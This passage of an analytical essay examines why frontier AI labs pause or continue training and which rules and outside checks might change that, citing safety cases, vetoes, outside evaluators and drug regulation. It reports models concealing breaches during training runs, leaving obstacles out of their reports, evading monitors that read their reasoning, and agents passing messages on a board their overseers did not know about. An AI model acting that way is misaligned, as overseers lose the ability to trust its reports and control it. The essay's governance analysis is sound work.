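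A six-week delay in pretraining may delay the finished model by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve the training data. Meanwhile, the company can use the chips to serve customers or train existing models further. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it was in no danger of running out of money.

Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol in November. These launches came before Amodei's essay, so they can't have been responses to it, but they show that Anthropic was giving up time in a close race.

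On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But they set no numerical threshold or timetable, so OpenAI could agree with Amodei without giving anything up immediately.

### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, closing at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise has several possible causes. One is that investors admired the company's caution, or at least didn't expect it to cost much.

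MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported beforehand. Many funds copy MSCI's share indexes, and those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. At 11:30 that morning the rise was only 8.5%, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026), which means that much of the day's rise came nearer the close.

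Other AI companies' shares were recovering too. CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports rises of more than 7% for Alphabet and almost 9% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Large swings were also normal for Anthropic's stock, which had gained 10.98% in the session before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Anyone who had read the prospectus had already known about the training delay for five weeks. The rise is therefore very weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

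### Why Anthropic might have done it

A rational lab can pause without a new incident if enough evidence has built up. By late October, Anthropic had to consider its own four break-ins and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and it trusted its tests less than before. It had also been finding many security holes, though it is unclear how many of the 18,000 it had found when it made the decision. So "without an incident" probably means only that there was no new incident. If the summer had been quieter, the company might not have delayed.

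On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate came too late to explain the decision to delay, which Anthropic had disclosed ten days before. But METR's researchers had been working inside the company since August and may already have shared their impressions.

Option value explains the timing well. The theft of model weights can't be undone, and a model has no trained weights to steal until training begins. Better pretraining data also has to be ready before pretraining starts. Both the security work and the data work are therefore best done beforehand. Option value doesn't fit perfectly, because a firm with a real option usually waits to learn something, and Anthropic is using much of the time to repair things.

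The company's written policy explains less of the November delay. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Competitors were also moving fast in November, but Anthropic delayed. Once it had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training, staff could treat the delay as following the rules, but the routines model doesn't explain why it raised them.

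Amodei's own beliefs are a better explanation. He had publicly called for slower development in September, before the company disclosed the delay. Under the scoring rule used for OpenAI's pauses, that counts as a modest hit for the chief executive model. It is only modest because he had wanted labs to slow down together, and a dominant leader acting on conviction might have ordered more than a later start date. Outsiders also don't know whether he overruled anyone.

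Some circumstantial evidence suggests bargaining. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned on 8 September over the risks of AI, and Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Managers could reasonably have worried about losing others. The result also looks a little like a deal, since research teams gave up time and people while product teams got their November launch. But nobody has publicly described an argument over the delay, so this evidence is too weak to count in favor of the bargaining model.

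Critics suspect that Anthropic was thinking of its reputation when it held back Mythos. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, published in April, Nolan (2026) called the hold an unusual stance for a company reportedly preparing to go public, but one that could benefit the company in the long run. Amodei would probably not deny that caution can be good for business. His "Race to the Top" strategy relies on visible good practice to attract recruits and customers, so that rivals copy it. He also presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Some of the cost of the delay is therefore an investment, so it is hard to say how much the company was prepared to lose.

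Reputation and policy goals better explain why Anthropic publicized the delay than why it chose to delay. Anthropic first disclosed the delay as a risk to investors, and Amodei used it in a public argument five weeks later, when he had legislation to propose. A company interested only in appearances could have publicized it more from the start.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings this year have come close to product launches or financial events, but admits that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. About three-quarters of the days from the start of September to the end of November fall within eleven days of at least one of those events, so a warning issued on a random date would probably look suspiciously timed too.

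Anthropic probably did pause on judgement rather than in response to an incident, and accepted some disadvantage in doing so. But it paused before training had begun, when stopping was less disruptive, and it was at least as worried about theft as about the model itself. Interrupting a training run over forty ambiguous results would be a quite different decision.

### What January could show

Outsiders can check Amodei's promise to extend the delay against later events, as long as they decide beforehand what would count as evidence.

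If Anthropic extends the delay without a new incident, just after a rival has launched a better model, that would be much stronger evidence than the original six weeks that it is waiting for the danger to fall. It would have more to lose by waiting, and it could no longer treat the delay as a short adjustment. A start in January would be ambiguous. It would support the same explanation if Anthropic also published what had improved, such as the results of outside experts' attempts to steal data from the new clusters. If Anthropic started as soon as engineers finished the clusters and gave no account of the model's alignment, the delay would look more like a wait for construction to finish.

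January was always the planned date, so starting training soon after a rival's launch wouldn't by itself show that competition ended the pause. People will suspect it anyway, and the suspicion would be fair if Anthropic had also relaxed its conditions. If another model breaks into somebody's systems in December, we will learn much less from an extension about whether Anthropic can pause on judgement alone, because the incident will be an obvious cause.

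## Whether rules and outside checks change the decision

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have stopped a training run solely because of ambiguous signs of misalignment. A lab might still be able to write its rules, or give outsiders enough access and power, so that the forty flagged runs would lead to a pause. Which rules or outside checks would work depends on what prevents a pause now, and each model of decision-making explains that differently.

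| Model | Remedy it recommends | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Make the lab pay for harm to others | Routines: the leaders never receive the evidence |
| Real option | Decide beforehand what result would cancel the launch | Bargaining: the people who want the launch rewrite the criterion |
| Routines | Create a category for concealed breaches, with an automatic stop | Sensemaking: staff call the runs "incomplete summaries", so the rule doesn't apply |
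| Bargaining | Give a safety office its own veto | Chief executive: the leader replaces whoever uses it |
| Chief executive | Let a board or regulator overrule the leader | Routines: the overseers see only what the usual reports contain |
| Garbage can | Make one person follow each warning until somebody explains it | Rational actor: the lab understands the danger and goes on because others would bear most of the loss |
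| Sensemaking | Have a second group describe the evidence independently | Routines: no procedure tells anyone what to do when the descriptions differ |

Heavier fines would lower a rational lab's threshold for pausing. But OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know about the agents' message board in May 2026, so fines could have helped only by giving the company a reason to look harder.

### Criteria fixed in advance

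The main argument for choosing a stopping criterion before training starts is that firms are good at finding reasons to keep a doubtful project going. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that published safety policies already set some conditions for halting development. However, ambiguous evidence of misalignment often meets none of these conditions.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an example. It was the company's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level but not a halt, so the company added safeguards and released the model. In OpenAI's tests, the model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.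 These findings are fairly close to the forty runs, and they didn't prevent the release.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its work. Without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better or OpenAI had become more tolerant. Better behavior is plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

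A rule that halts training at more than one concealed breach per 10,000 runs would supply the missing criterion, but its effect depends on how reviewers label the 40 runs. If they label 21 as only incomplete summaries, the remaining 19 amount to about one breach per 10,500 runs, and training continues. The lab would then be arguing about labels instead of whether to stop. It could reduce this problem by using reviewers who don't know the threshold or the running total.

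A lab's management can usually waive or rewrite its own criteria, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A criterion shared by all labs would be harder to waive and would put a cautious lab at less of a disadvantage. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common thresholds, the first based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Labs would place their models relative to these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that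 perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, the Greek site InfoCom reports. Such a threshold would also do little about worrying behaviour in a model that hadn't reached it.

### Safety cases

Safety cases, like the one that OpenAI's September incident undermined, come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares that history with their use in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that labs could also use them to decide whether their own staff should use a model.

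In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The process has four steps, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team argues that its training methods, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team replies.
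3. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each can veto the run.
4. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the lab starts a plan to pause all the training that relies on it.

Like the 30-minute rule for alarms, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The best evidence that it matters is OpenAI's wide halt in September, after a minor incident disproved an assumption in the safety case.

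Whether the forty runs undermine the lab's case depends on what the lab has claimed. They directly contradict a case that relies on the model reporting its own breaches, but they don't affect one that relies only on the model having no internet access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about this reliance on lists of known risks. He would also count an attempted breach as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

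OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it can still proceed with something weaker. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

People can also write a safety case for a conclusion they have already reached. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review found that the people who prepared it had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, so checking only that the document existed would not have shown whether the plane was safe. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution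 against assuming the conclusion in this way, provided the dissenter has enough time and doesn't depend on the training team for promotion.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Unlike most of these rules, Anthropic's new waiting period doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of evidence. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait applies even if the model looks well behaved, so staff don't have to win an argument over ambiguous evidence to secure the delay.

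Fourteen days may be too short to find much. If staff studying a new model would take 30 days on average to find a serious fault, with the same chance of discovery each day, they would find it within 14 days in about 37% of cases. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for legislation, which would raise that figure to between 86% and 95%.

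Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström isn't persuaded. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

Anthropic can waive the rule, and it also decides which work the rule covers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so the rule's coverage depends on where the company draws the line between them and capability research. Much research could plausibly count as either. The exemption is also a problem if the model has a hidden aim, because alignment research may be the worst job to give it.

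In the test case, the wait wouldn't apply yet because the model is still in training. It would begin when training ended, but the lab could still launch the model during the wait because the rule restricts research rather than sales.

### A veto outside the project

If bargaining explains why labs don't pause, the natural remedy is to give the safety side a veto. NASA tried something similar. In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that a programme manager couldn't dismiss damage as normal.

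NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, who appointed experts, called warrant holders, to make the final technical decisions about particular systems. Within about two years a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this arrangement with one based in the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. Engineers there still have a line of authority separate from the project manager's. If they disagree with a project, the dispute can go up both lines to the administrator.

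A dispute soon reached Griffin. At a review in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's flight, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Griffin approved the launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would put more pressure on later flights. The two objectors accepted that the crew would have a refuge and didn't appeal. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

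Objections now reached NASA's leader openly, an improvement since Columbia, when engineers couldn't get images of the wing. But the leader could still waive the objections, as the chief executive model would predict.

OpenAI's proposed vetoes could make more difference, at least in theory. The three senior people who put the chance of misalignment at 2.5%, 4.8% and 17% would have voted to continue, but if each had a veto, the lab would pause. Vetoes also stop more of the harmless runs. If each of three people would independently veto 10% of harmless runs, together they would block about 27% of them, and the lab's leaders might soon want to have fewer vetoes or give them to more agreeable people.

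Employees without a veto can be easy to ignore. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. This is stronger evidence for the bargaining model than anything in the record of OpenAI's pauses, because the executives apparently put the schedule ahead of a specific warning. Employees also said that Greg Brockman and the head of information security made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. A veto that applied only to decisions reaching Altman would therefore not have covered this one.

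A veto is also less secure if the company can fire the person who holds it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. OpenAI answered that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even justified dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious if they don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong.

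### Evaluators inside the lab

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the lab for a career, and may describe odd evidence differently from people who have grown used to it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

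thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, among them that models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The forty runs would bear on both claims, so they would be less likely to fall between categories here than in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

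Critics think this falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Access to Slack matters because an early warning may exist only in a conversation there. An evaluator without it might never have heard about the agents' messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

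None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a run, so the lab can read a finding and continue without waiving anything. Evaluators also may not be able to check how the lab responds. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times.

Evaluators help most when leaders lack information about the danger or interpret the evidence in the way that suits them. If leaders already know the danger and accept it, evaluators can still change the decision by making a launch embarrassing, but a report that takes four months would come too late for a launch eight weeks away.

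### A legal power to stop training

A lab can't waive a court order or a regulator's ban, although it can appeal or lobby to change the law. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its guardrails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit. California has also sued OpenAI.

Existing rules mostly let the lab decide whether to stop training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models the company has released but only some internal use. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes American guidance that developers should confirm they have contained a misbehaving agent before letting agents resume work. This would be a useful condition for restarting, but it is voluntary.

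Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. thezvi supports most of this but suspects that a required risk report would be easy to game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

Drug regulation shows how a law can deal with ambiguous evidence. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people has to file a plan and wait 30 days, during which the Food and Drug Administration can put the trial on hold. The agency can hold an early-stage trial if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. A similar rule for AI training would cover the forty runs without anyone having to classify them first. It would need a regulator that understood the training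 well enough to tell a real gap in the evidence from an ordinary one, and that could decide within weeks.

### Treating the threat as real for a while

Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson studied the Columbia disaster in *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (2006). They observed that there is often a "recovery window" between the first sign of trouble and the accident, and that organizations tend to waste it waiting for proof. They advise organizations to assume for a limited time that the threat is real, and to use that time for quick, inexpensive experiments. They also recommend practising this beforehand, so that raising an alarm doesn't seem like an accusation.

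For the lab, this could mean a one-week stop to test the suspect environments and check how the model behaves when the context indicates that nobody will score its summaries. If the loss from delay is proportional to time, it is 0.5 for one week, compared with 3 for six. The expected loss from the possible fault is 9.3, so the stop is worthwhile if it averts a little over 5% of that. A week without experiments probably wouldn't avert that much. False alarms also add up. A lab that received ten such warnings a year, each with a 9.3% chance of being real, would stop for ten weeks to catch about one real fault.

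Hospitals have tested a similar idea with medical emergency teams. Patients often show signs of deterioration for hours before their hearts stop, but ward staff may hesitate to call for help. To lower the threshold for calling, hospitals let staff summon a team of experts when a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure or consciousness crosses a set limit. Staff can also call simply because they are seriously worried, which lets them act on evidence that the other criteria don't cover.

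The MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurements and four months of training, the researchers compared the two groups for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new teams | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
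| Cardiac arrest, unexpected death or unplanned move to intensive care | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the difference in outcomes could easily have been due to chance. One likely reason is that staff often didn't follow the new rule. They had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. Outcomes also improved across the two groups combined, which made any effect of the teams harder to detect. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon pooled later studies in a 2015 review and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests among adults, but most of those studies weren't randomized, and hospitals were changing in other ways at the same time.

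The MERIT trial is a reason not to assume that people will use a lower threshold just because it exists. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, makes a similar point about labs. He thinks the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The trial partly supports him, but calls nearly tripled, so rules and training can change what people do.

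A lab could measure its own version of the 30% figure. Each month, someone outside the research teams would take a random sample of logs, find the cases that met the criteria for raising an alarm, and check how often anyone had raised one. The agents' messages in late May would have counted as a case that met the criteria but for which no one raised an alarm.
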